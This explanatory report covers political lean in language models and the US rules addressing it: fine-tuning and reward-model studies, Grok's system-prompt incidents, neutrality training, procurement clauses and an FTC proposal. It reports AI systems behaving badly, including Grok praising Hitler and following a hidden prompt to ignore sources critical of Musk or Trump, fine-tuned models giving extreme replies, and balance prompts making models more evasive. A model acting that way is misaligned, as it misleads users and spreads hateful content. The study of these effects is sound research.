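Rozado also showed that a small amount of data can shift a finished model's politics. He fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training it further on a small, chosen set of examples. About 7 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from conservative magazines, books and model-written answers moved it clearly to the right, and a similar amount of left-wing material moved it left. The main pretraining mix for OLMo 3 is almost a million times larger than either set.

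More recent work shifted a model's lean with far less text, none of it openly partisan. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 questions about economics. One version of the answers stressed free markets and scepticism of government intervention, another took the left-wing view, and a third was balanced. The answers were in dry academic prose, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation check. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models about other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, and had a model score each reply from 0 to 1 for lean. Training on the right-wing answers moved these replies 0.186 to the right on average, and training on the left-wing answers moved them 0.168 to the left.

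Some of the replies were extreme. When prompted to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-wing version produced an argument that real redistribution of power typically needs violence or a credible threat of it. A reply from one of the right-wing versions attributed most of the gap between Black and white IQ scores to genes. Models trained on right-wing economics were also slightly more likely to choose "right", "clockwise" or "starboard" when prompted for a direction.

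The result most relevant to commercial chatbots came from training GPT-4.1 on 50 answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human-resources consultant. The answers discussed hiring and conflict at work, treated individual complaints as signs of wider structural problems, and put the affected employee's perspective first. Training on them moved the model's answers on other subjects 0.152 to the left, about 90% as far as training on the left-wing economics did. A company could easily include text like this in post-training because it sounds professional, without thinking about politics.

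These figures warrant some caution. The shifts were much smaller in Google's open model Gemma 3, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. They were also small when the researchers used poll questions instead of a model's scoring, and the most extreme replies came from leading questions. But scores from three other companies' models largely matched the original ones, and a multiple-choice version that needed no model to score it showed the same pattern.

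### Does training for truth move a model left?

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether rewarding truth alone would produce a political lean. They trained reward models only to score true statements higher than false ones. The statements came from four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, school science questions, questions designed to lead models into errors, and 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods generated by other models. They trained reward models of three sizes on each dataset, for 12 combinations in total.

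The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-wing and a right-wing view on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-wing statements got the higher average score. The gap usually grew with model size.

The lean might have come from political content in the "true" statements. Fulay and colleagues searched for such statements, found them in about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and removed them before training. Style was another possible cause. If false statements and right-wing statements both contained "not" more often, a reward model could penalise the word and appear to penalise right-wing views. To check, they trained a very simple model that used only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the lean on the generated facts but not on the other three datasets, so style may well explain the lean on the generated facts.

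Other confounds are harder to dismiss. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have written more convincing ones for the side it leaned towards. The reward models also started from pretrained models, whose training data included a great deal of text about politics, so training on facts may have brought out a lean they already had.

In the truth-trained models, the left-wing tilt on climate change was less than a third of the tilt on labour unions, and on taxation and the death penalty the models preferred the right-wing statements. These results don't fit the popular explanation that models lean left because the facts support left-wing views. If that were the cause, the tilt should be strongest on topics where one party disputes the science, like climate change, and weaker on labour unions, where the argument is largely about whose interests should count. The experiment shows that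 training a model for truth can give it a political lean that its developers didn't ask for, but it doesn't show that the views the model leans toward are true.

### Is a left lean inevitable?

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, the philosopher Hagendorff (2025) argued that a model trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily" lean left. Developers treat harmlessness as avoiding hatred, discrimination and exclusion. Psychologists have found that liberals base their moral judgments mainly on harm and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' guidelines don't mention. Honesty means following the best evidence, and people who deny climate change or the effectiveness of vaccines are more common on the far right. Hagendorff concluded that researchers who call the lean a defect are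 in effect arguing for models that are less honest and more harmful.

This is partly right, because an honest model will more often contradict a side whose position depends on a factual error. But honesty can't settle how much to tax the rich or how many immigrants to admit, and neither can avoiding harm, because both sides appeal to it. Opponents of abortion think it kills a child, and many gun owners think a ban would leave them defenceless. Avoiding harm leads to a left-wing answer only if somebody has decided which harms count.

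Developers shape a model's lean when they choose its training data. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) followed two versions of OLMo through the same stages of post-training. The version for ordinary chat acquired a strong preference for harmless options when it trained on ranked pairs of answers. The version for step-by-step reasoning never did, because its pairs ranked the quality of reasoning instead of an assistant's conduct. The study was about harmlessness, not politics, but it shows that even this basic preference depends on what developers choose to rank.

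Hagendorff's claim is also testable, because a single honest and harmless model without a lean would refute it. High scores for even-handedness, like those in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), can't do this because they don't show which side a model prefers. The Washington Post's test and its replication come closer to refuting the claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always gave both sides, and most of Claude Opus 4.8's answers were even-handed, even though Google and Anthropic train these models heavily against harmful output. Claude's other answers were mostly centre-left, however, so its lean hasn't gone completely. These results are consistent with a weaker claim, that training for honesty and harmlessness tends to produce a left lean unless the developer works against it.

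### A few words in the system prompt

The system prompt can also shift a model's politics, as incidents with xAI's Grok showed in 2025. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, and it started publishing Grok's prompts.

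The instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts in July had the worst results, with Grok praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI, the underlying model hadn't changed and the faulty instructions were live for about 16 hours. They also made Grok match the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. This is the company's own account, but it fits what Tam found in Llama. A model learns to write in many political voices during pretraining, and a short instruction may be enough to bring one of them out.

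Instructions meant to produce neutrality are safer, but they have drawbacks too. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the even-handedness passage from its public system prompt. They used matched requests about opposed subjects, such as gun control and gun rights, and scored whether the model's rhetoric was equally kind or harsh to both and whether it fully did what the user asked. The passage raised the score for balanced rhetoric from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered the score for helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%. Claude became fairer largely by being more cautious with all users. Anthropic says the system prompt makes a substantial difference but is "not a foolproof method".

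### What a developer can adjust

Changing the pretraining data is the most expensive option and gives the least control. A developer would have to classify an enormous amount of text, decide what to remove, and retrain the model from scratch. Ordinary quality filtering doesn't help much, since Ceron and colleagues found that pretraining datasets with very different filtering leaned the same way on all eight issues. Deliberately removing left-wing documents would also remove their other content, such as information about renewable energy or affordable housing.

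Fine-tuning is inexpensive and reliably changes a model's answers on the chosen topic, but it is hard to keep the change from spreading to other topics. Graham and colleagues tried to limit the spread by mixing their economics answers with an equal number of ordinary assistant replies. The model with left-wing training still kept about half its shift on other subjects, while the right-wing one kept a clear shift on only two of ten. Even the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right of where it had started. General ability hardly changed, with nearly all the models scoring within one percentage point of the original on a test of school mathematics, so a developer who checks only ordinary benchmarks would miss the political change. One inexpensive precaution is to put a few of the training examples into the prompt before fine-tuning and look at the answers to unrelated questions.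 In Graham and colleagues' tests, this usually predicted the direction of the shift but underestimated its size.

Developers can also reward balance directly. Anthropic has done this since early 2024 by rewarding answers that fit its list of character traits. Phan and colleagues published a more explicit method and tried it on Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They wanted to remove differences that a user would struggle to notice in a single answer. For example, GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms when they asked it to criticise Christianity, but when they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered a narrower critique.

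For each training topic, they first had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a left-leaning and a right-leaning reply. A judge then placed Qwen's own reply on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right) between the two, and also scored how helpful it was. The reward was

reward = balance × helpfulness

The balance score is highest at 3, the midpoint, and falls in both directions. The researchers multiplied it by the helpfulness score, so a perfectly balanced reply that doesn't help the user earns no reward. If they had rewarded balance alone, Qwen could have learned to hedge or refuse. On a second set of prompts, they rewarded only helpfulness, so that the model would carry out requests from either political side.

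Training on only about 1,000 prompts raised Qwen's score for balanced rhetoric from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. On Anthropic's paired requests, which it hadn't trained on, even-handedness rose from 82% to 98% and refusals fell from 4% to zero. Its preferences between policies also moved towards the centre. A welcome side effect appeared in an unrelated test, where the model had to choose between outcomes for different groups of people and came closer to valuing their lives equally.

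This is the best evidence so far that a developer can reduce lean without making a model evasive, but it comes from one fairly small model, and neither score measures the essays' accuracy. Zero refusals may also not suit every company, since some test requests are for one-sided attacks on a religion or a politician. The scores also depend on who measures them. Phan and colleagues gave Grok 4.3 only 53% on the paired requests, while Anthropic had given Grok 4 96% using a different grader and xAI's system prompt.

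The method's precision is limited mainly by its midpoint. Qwen learned to aim halfway between two replies that Gemini wrote. Phan and colleagues checked these replies for quality, but they acknowledged that if one side's were systematically more extreme than the other's, Qwen would learn a tilted midpoint as balance.

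## What must a model do to be bought by the US government?

A company qualifies to sell a model to the US government by handing over documents, making promises in a contract and letting the purchasing agency check the model's answers. Neither Executive Order 14319 nor the White House guidance on applying it sets a required test, minimum score or maximum political lean. They also don't define a political midpoint, which a developer would need before training a model towards it.

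The order binds agencies, not companies. The White House budget office tells agencies how to apply it, and agencies put terms into their contracts. Only those terms bind the seller, and they have varied a good deal between agencies and between drafts.

### What the order forbids

The "ideological neutrality" principle requires models to be neutral and nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It separately bans developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments.

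DEI is the only dogma named in the principle. The preamble in the Federal Register calls it one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI models, and includes in it the "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex". Besides the Gemini pictures, the preamble gives two examples. One model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but accepted the same request for other races. Another told a user not to "misgender" anybody, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. All three examples show bias towards the left. A conservative slant would break the same rule, but agencies have no example of one. Singling out one set of opinions may also make the order harder to defend in court.

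The exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily see lets an agency speechwriter ask for a one-sided speech. Neil Chilson reads it as also letting a company sell an openly slanted model. But the exception applies only to the rule about what developers encode, and the rule that models must be neutral tools has no exception. Gab says it built its model Arya on conservative principles, so Arya might comply with the first rule and break the second.

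The word "intentionally" is just as important. Much of the political lean in current models seems to come from pretraining text and from post-training choices that weren't meant to be political. A developer that never chose its model's lean hasn't intentionally encoded it. It's less clear whether leaving the lean in place after a test reveals it counts as intentional.

### What agencies must collect

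Vought's guidance of December 2025, known as M-26-04, repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must get enough information from a seller to judge whether a model complies, and they must always request four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses of the model
- a model, system or data card, which usually summarises the training, the known risks and some test results
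- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

Large developers already publish most of this. None of the four items has to include a measurement of political lean, so an agency could meet the minimum requirements without learning which way a model leans.

An agency that wants to know more can ask for optional disclosures, such as the methods and results of the seller's own bias tests. Vought's example is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", which is how Anthropic tests Claude. The agency can also ask how the model handles ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones, and whether the seller uses red teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad answers). It can ask about training done outside the United States and changes made to satisfy a foreign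 government's rules. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour).

Each agency mostly decides how much to ask for. Vought suggests that a chatbot for the public may need extra documentation. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, he expects truth-seeking to matter more than ideological neutrality.

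Under the guidance, agencies should label the relevant contract terms "material to eligibility and payment", which makes it easier to end the contract for default if the seller breaks them. The guidance reserves termination for a seller that refuses to correct a violation, so a company shouldn't lose its contract over one slanted answer. Agencies should also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they use an option to extend one.

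The guidance exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where they can. It also doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Agencies needn't apply the requirements to models they get under a free open-source licence, but they should check such models before using them. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

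### Three versions of one clause

Many other agencies buy through GSA's contracts, and GSA set out to write a standard clause for AI purchases. The clause's wording on neutrality changed in each version. The decommissioning costs in the last row of the table are the costs of taking a model out of service after the government ends a contract.

| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
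| Contractor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the principles | "Ensure" that the model follows the principles | Make "reasonable efforts" towards factual and objective answers |
| Names DEI as a dogma | Yes | No | No |
| Bans embedding partisan judgments | Yes | Yes, and lists methods such as fine-tuning and system prompts | No |
| Government may suspend use | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | At any time |
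| Contractor's liability for decommissioning | All reasonable costs | Up to a percentage that the contracting officer fills in | Up to 25% of the affected order |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every kind of AI system, not just language models. It restored the reference to DEI that Vought had left out, but omitted the order's exception for judgments that a user prompts or can see. On a literal reading, a developer that trained its model to write one-sided speeches on request might have broken the rule. The draft would also have barred systems from refusing requests because of the seller's "discretionary policies". This would have removed an option that some companies rely on, since refusing is one of the simplest ways for a chatbot to stay out of a political dispute.

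The government could also test a system at any time with its own benchmarks, including for "unsolicited ideological content". The contractor had to supply tools to run these tests automatically, but the government didn't have to disclose the questions or the method.

Contractors objected strongly. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April. In June, GSA asked for comments on a new draft, citing "the complexity of the issue" in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026).

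The June draft applied only to language models that process government data. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, listed several concessions, including protection for trade secrets and a cap on decommissioning costs. The government would also have to give a contractor written notice and time to fix the problem before ending its contract for cause. But the June draft was stricter than the March draft on neutrality. It required a contractor to "ensure" that the model followed the principles, while the March draft had required only "commercial efforts" to do so.

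The October clause removed both the neutrality requirement and the ban on partisan judgments. Under the replacement text Will quoted, a contractor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to answer factual questions, prioritizing accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. It must also acknowledge uncertainty. This keeps most of the truth-seeking principle, in a weaker form.

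The government kept its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", along with bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factors it chooses. The word "unsolicited" partly restores the exception in Trump's order, because it excludes content that the user requested, such as a speech. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any material change that makes a model's output materially more biased.

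The agency no longer has to wait for a performance problem to suspend a model, so an official who objects to a model's politics needn't prove anything before switching it off. This may matter less than it seems, since a customer can always stop using a chatbot it dislikes.

As Will (2026) noted in *‘Hallelujah’*, GSA deleted the list of "unbiased AI principles" from the clause, but the government can still request documents and testing methods tied to them. Contractors presumably have to look up the principles in the order.

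### Sellers' objections and GSA's answers

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell commercial products and services to the government, went through the neutrality wording line by line in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

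The coalition argued that no company can promise to meet a requirement that a language model "must be truthful", because all current models sometimes state false things as facts. Under such a requirement, a seller could owe decommissioning costs for a flaw that every competing product shares. The coalition suggested "commercially reasonable efforts" instead, which was close to GSA's wording in March. GSA largely accepted this in October.

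The coalition also objected that the terms "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" were subjective and untestable, so two contracting officers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. It asked for testable criteria or a reference to an established evaluation method. GSA dropped the terms but supplied no criteria. The same objection now applies to "unsolicited ideological content", which the government can test for however it likes. Some tests of political lean exist, but GSA would have had trouble choosing one because their results depend so much on how they are set up.

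The companies' most common objection was that the rule would hold contractors responsible for models they didn't train. Many contractors build products on another company's model. The coalition said that such firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", because a model's political lean depends mainly on its training and not on the contractor's system prompt. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called the assumption that it could answer for those models "fundamentally flawed and irrational". It urged GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no independent authority to issue a government-wide rule.

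The coalition was partly right. A firm that rents a model can't retrain it or inspect its training data, but it controls the system prompt, which can change the model's political lean considerably. It would be reasonable to hold the firm responsible for the effect of its own instructions. The coalition proposed roughly this when it asked GSA to limit liability to faults connected with the contractor's own conduct.

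Nvidia had the opposite worry. If GSA's terms applied to whoever trained the model, they would cover publishers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, even when those publishers have no contract with the government and never see its data. Since those publishers couldn't comply, their models would be excluded. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, also called these obligations unworkable for open-weight developers.

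GSA partly accommodated them. Under the October clause, contractors pass the terms down only to subcontractors that handle government data. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a contractor can show that it complied through attestations from those subcontractors and records of its own checks. It must report only material violations, within 72 hours, whereas the June draft required it to report any known breach, however small. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule, but GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, which lets officials use it before the formal rulemaking takes place.

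Jessica Tillipman, who runs the government procurement law programme at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah". She told Will that the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that the shorter clause would do much less harm but that an official could still use it to "force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported testing models for bias but worried that the government might label content it dislikes as "ideological" and refuse to work with the company that produced it. How officials use the testing right will matter more than its wording, and the clause has been mandatory only since 19 October.

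### The Energy Department and the Pentagon

M-26-04 still requires agencies to address the Unbiased AI Principles in every new contract for a language model, even though GSA deleted the neutrality requirement from one clause. An agency that buys through GSA may therefore have to add its own terms, and some departments have written much stricter ones.

Under a clause in the Energy Department's acquisition letter of 8 May 2026, an AI system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour. Unlike the order, this clause concerns what the model does, regardless of what the developer intended. For example, a claim by OpenAI that it never intended GPT-5.5 to lean left would be a good defence against the order's ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgments, but not against the department's clause.

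The clause also narrows the order's exception. A model may take sides when a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, but a company can't excuse a slant by disclosing it. The word "viewpoint" is also very broad. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, an accurate answer disfavours one viewpoint, so a contractor that took the neutrality rule literally would break the truth-seeking one. The department presumably doesn't intend that, but the clause doesn't specify which rule has priority.

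The letter doesn't yet apply to the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run facilities such as the national laboratories. The department said applying the policy to research and development was too complex for now and promised further guidance.

The Pentagon's memo of 20 October gives its buyers more freedom. Harper described three templates that came with it. The office that wants the model uses the first to record which disclosures it needs. The second lists the documents bidders must submit, and the third is contract language for the description of the work. Buyers must comply with the principles but can adapt the wording to the purchase and its risks. Many military systems probably fall under M-26-04's national security exemption, so the memo may apply to fewer purchases than its mandatory tone suggests.

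An earlier Pentagon directive had gone further, giving officials 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary criterion for buying AI. In R Street's *Tech leader*, a critic called that deadline "unrealistic for such a fundamentally difficult challenge". The directive also called for contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model, the central issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

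### Selling a chatbot, step by step

Suppose a small software firm wants to sell the Energy Department a chatbot that answers the public's questions about energy. The firm has written the system prompt and connected the chatbot to the department's documents, but it rents the model itself from a large developer. (The firm is invented, but the terms come from the department's letter.)

Before the department invites bids, the office that wants the chatbot completes an impact assessment covering privacy, security, human oversight and the need for bias tests. If the chatbot's output were the main basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as who gets a grant, the department's chief AI officer would have to agree in writing. A chatbot that only gives out information would probably not need this agreement.

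The firm's bid must include a plan for testing and reducing bias, documentation of the model, and a description of where its data comes from. Once it wins the contract, the firm must provide and maintain, at its own expense, an acceptable use policy, an account of the system's capabilities and limits, a data card, and a user guide. The department can also ask for the system prompt and safety policies, the results of red teaming, and a report on how the firm modified the developer's model.

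The firm then promises that default answers won't promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. It must run documented tests for systematic bias, including paired prompts where feasible. For an energy chatbot, a tester might request the case for subsidising solar power in one prompt and the case against it in the other. The firm must recheck its compliance every year and give advance notice of material changes likely to affect neutrality. The clause doesn't set a passing score for these tests, though the department can supply its own test questions.

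Suppose users ask whether the government should subsidise solar power, and the chatbot keeps recommending that it should. A few complaints would go through the firm's ordinary reporting process. If the department reasonably concludes that the firm has materially broken the clause, it can send a written notice with a deadline. The firm must then submit a plan and fix the problem for free. If it misses the deadline, the department can withhold payment, suspend some of the chatbot's functions or end the contract. The department can also record the failure in the firm's performance evaluation, which may hurt its chances of winning other federal work.

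The firm can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon, and that might be enough. But instructions to be even-handed can also make a model less helpful, so the department could end up with a chatbot that avoids the question. If the model still leans politically, only the developer can retrain it. The Energy Department's clause applies to subcontractors at every level, so in principle the developer has to accept it too. But the coalition told GSA that the major model providers won't negotiate their standard terms, and a small customer has little chance of changing that. If the developer refuses the clause, the firm could still be liable under it.

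Under GSA's October clause alone, the same firm would promise much less. It would need to make reasonable efforts to ensure accurate answers, supply existing documentation on request, report material violations and let the government test the chatbot. It wouldn't have to guarantee that the chatbot was neutral about solar subsidies, and its liability for decommissioning would be capped at a quarter of the order's value. The agency could still suspend the chatbot as soon as an official objected to one of its answers.

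## How have officials pressed companies outside government purchasing?

Purchasing terms bind only companies that choose to sell to the government, so officials need other powers to change what the public gets from chatbots. Since 2025 they have mainly tried demanding internal documents and using consumer protection law, which bans companies from deceiving their customers.

The most ambitious attempt to press companies outside government purchasing is the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed on 1 July by a vote of two to none. The FTC argues that a company may break the law by secretly steering its AI towards ideological goals. The policy would apply to companies that market AI, whether or not they have a federal contract.

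At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC intends to use a power it already has, not create a new law. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a law firm's alert, says policy statements are normally "the least binding form of guidance". Companies would still have reason to take this one seriously, because the FTC can investigate and sue them.

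### What counts as deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC has to show three things:

- The company made a claim, left something out or did something else that could mislead. The claim can be implied.
- This was likely to mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably.
- It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what the consumer did, such as buying or relying on the product.

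The FTC doesn't need to find a customer who was actually deceived, as the media advocacy group Free Press (2026) acknowledged in its comments on the proposal.

Earlier AI cases fitted this test easily. The FTC alleged, for example, that DoNotPay had misled customers about what its "robot lawyer" could do. An investigator can check for that by comparing the product with its advertisements. The new proposal, as Inside Privacy noted, concerns the goals a company designs its AI to pursue, which customers can't see and advertisements rarely mention.

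The FTC would therefore often have to rely on an implied claim. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, agreed that AI products have no exemption from Section 5, but argued that the agency needs outside evidence, such as a survey, of what consumers took an implied claim to mean. Some companies may have made this easier for the FTC by being more explicit. OpenAI, for example, has said publicly that it aims for ChatGPT to be objective by default, and the FTC could use that statement as evidence in a deception case.

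### From advertising to steering

According to *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FTC starts from the belief that companies selling AI have promised, "explicitly and implicitly", output that "faithfully and accurately achieves users' stated objectives". Because no company can promise perfection, the FTC takes the promise to be the best output that technology and resources allow.

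The FTC then argues that people believe the promise. They use AI for education, health, money and personal relationships. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* reports that the agency cites one developer's finding that consumers accept AI output without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. The FTC concludes that a reasonable user expects accuracy unless the company says otherwise.

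The 90% figure is weak support for this. It shows that people seldom check answers, perhaps because they trust the chatbot or find checking tedious, but it doesn't show what they believe about the developer's goals. When the Polarization Research Lab asked Americans to rate chatbots' answers in 2025, members of both parties saw a slant in most models, which makes it harder to argue that the slant is hidden. The FTC could reply that those people were looking for slant, unlike someone who wants help with homework.

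The FTC considers it deceptive for a company to steer its model away from what users asked for or would expect. Its main example is a developer that "surreptitiously" trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. The agency also mentions companies that give in to public pressure on sensitive topics or promote their own policy preferences. A customer who expects an accurate answer is misled whatever the company's motive.

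The FTC does not consider it deceptive when a model states something false because of the limits of the technology (a "hallucination"), unless the company has misled people about how often that happens. The agency also accepts that users may ask for inaccurate output, such as fiction, and that developers have to balance accuracy against other goals, such as clarity and brevity.

These limits exclude much of the political lean that researchers have measured. Like the ban on "intentionally" encoding judgments in Trump's purchasing order, the FTC's deception theory doesn't cover a lean that the developer never intended. The agency's example also concerns a factual question, while researchers mostly ask about matters like taxes and the death penalty, which have no single accurate answer. Proving that ChatGPT leans left on the death penalty would therefore fall well short of proving deception.

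In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) objected that the agency "does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer". The FTC could have cited the February 2025 instruction for Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. That instruction fits the FTC's theory about as closely as any known case, because it was political, concerned a factual question, and was hidden from users until some of them found it.

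CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias* found that the FTC's statement on ideological bias in AI doesn't mention Musk or xAI, and mentions Grok only in a footnote citing an advertisement that calls it a "truth-seeking AI companion". Anthropic, which has clashed with the Trump administration, appears in more than half a dozen footnotes, many of them framed as examples of ideological bias. This difference gives companies a reason to doubt that the FTC would apply its legal theory evenly, though it doesn't make the theory wrong.

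### What a company would have to disclose

A company could avoid liability by telling users what its model is for. The notice would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect. A sentence "buried in terms of service" would not be enough, and a one-time notice might not be either if the company's later marketing gave the opposite impression.

Steptoe found little guidance on what would count as adequate disclosure. Arnold & Porter couldn't tell whether it would be enough for a developer to display "This assistant is designed to comply with anti-discrimination law" above every conversation. Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the FTC would struggle to prove deception because most language models already come with disclosure statements. That argument seems hasty, because the familiar warning that a chatbot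 "can make mistakes" doesn't disclose a political goal.

Under the disclosure rule, Gab would probably be fairly safe because it advertises Arya's conservative principles. A company that tried to build a neutral model and promised customers neutrality would be more exposed, because the FTC could accuse it of breaking that promise.

Still, there is a reasonable case for the proposal. Users can't read a model's training data, and often can't read its system prompt, so they can't discover a hidden goal themselves. Consumer law exists partly for such situations. The remedy is also fairly modest on paper, since a company could keep its slant if it disclosed it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he wanted to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" and linked the policy to Trump's goal of American dominance in AI.

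The America First Legal Foundation, a conservative group founded by Trump adviser Stephen Miller, urged the FTC to adopt the statement "in full". According to CyberScoop, the group argued that models from OpenAI and Anthropic "have been programmed" to treat progressive values as neutral truth, and that no reasonable consumer would expect this from the companies' advertising. Tests support the complaint that the models lean left, but not the claim that anyone programmed the lean deliberately, which the FTC would have to show under its own theory.

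### The order behind the proposal

The FTC was acting on Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025 to limit state regulation of AI. The order gave the agency 90 days to issue a statement explaining when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs" (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The agency published its proposal almost four months after the deadline.

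Executive Order 14365 singled out Colorado's AI act, which it said might "force AI models to produce false results". The act, passed in 2024 as SB 24-205, covered AI used for decisions such as who gets a mortgage, a university place or a job interview, and had little to do with political opinions. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to make disclosures, report problems and prevent "algorithmic discrimination". This included disparate impact, where a system applies the same rule to everybody but one group does worse under it. The act exempted systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

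Suppose an employer uses AI to rank job applicants, and the system ranks women lower than men on average. The developer fears liability and adjusts the rankings. The FTC is concerned that the employer expected the best prediction of who would do the job well and doesn't know it bought adjusted rankings instead.

Twenty-one attorneys general, writing through the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), replied that such corrections don't make a model less accurate. They cited a tool for predicting genetic disease risk that works less well for non-white patients because most of its training data came from white people. Correcting for that would improve the predictions. But the attorneys general overstated the point. If two groups really differ in what a system is predicting, forcing equal results makes the predictions somewhat worse. Whether a correction reduces accuracy depends on the system,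 so the FTC can't assume it always does.

The attorneys general had a stronger argument about what customers expect. An employer presumably wants a hiring tool that won't get it sued. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal discrimination case over software that automatically rejected applicants above a certain age. A customer who knew about that case would probably be glad to learn that the developer had checked for discrimination.

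*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had already repealed the act when the FTC published its proposal. The state enacted a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. Its rules on disclosure and consumer rights start on 1 January 2027, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane says the FTC thinks the new law has the same fault as the old one, because an AI company could still be liable for discrimination that results from a customer's use of its product.

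Some critics of the FTC also dislike Colorado's law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the replacement would itself violate free speech by pushing companies to train models in a particular way, add caveats or withhold some answers.

### Can the FTC override a state law?

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Congress can state in a statute that it overrides state law, but the FTC concedes that the FTC Act doesn't do so. The agency relies instead on implied pre-emption, in which a court finds that the two laws can't operate together.

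The simplest conflict between state and federal law arises when nobody can obey both. The FTC argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers would create such a conflict, and that complying with the state law is no defence under Section 5. But the agency's disclosure rule weakens this argument, because a developer could comply with both laws by adjusting its hiring tool to satisfy Colorado and clearly telling every customer that it had done so.

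Arnold & Porter noted that courts can also set aside a state law that obstructs the purpose of a federal one, even if obeying both is possible. The FTC might argue that Colorado's law makes hidden distortion more likely, because developers would change outputs in ways that are hard to explain to customers. That would be harder to prove, since the agency would need evidence about how developers behave.

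The FTC can't override state law just by issuing a statement. The attorneys general cited a 1986 Supreme Court decision that an agency can pre-empt state law only within the authority Congress has given it. Colorado's law would stay in force until a court ruled otherwise. In practice, the statement would help companies, which could quote it when challenging a state law or negotiating with a state regulator. Even the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, said that this part of the proposal "requires substantial clarification".

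### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI had already sued on 9 April 2026 to stop the original act before it took effect on 30 June. The company argued that parts of the act violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.
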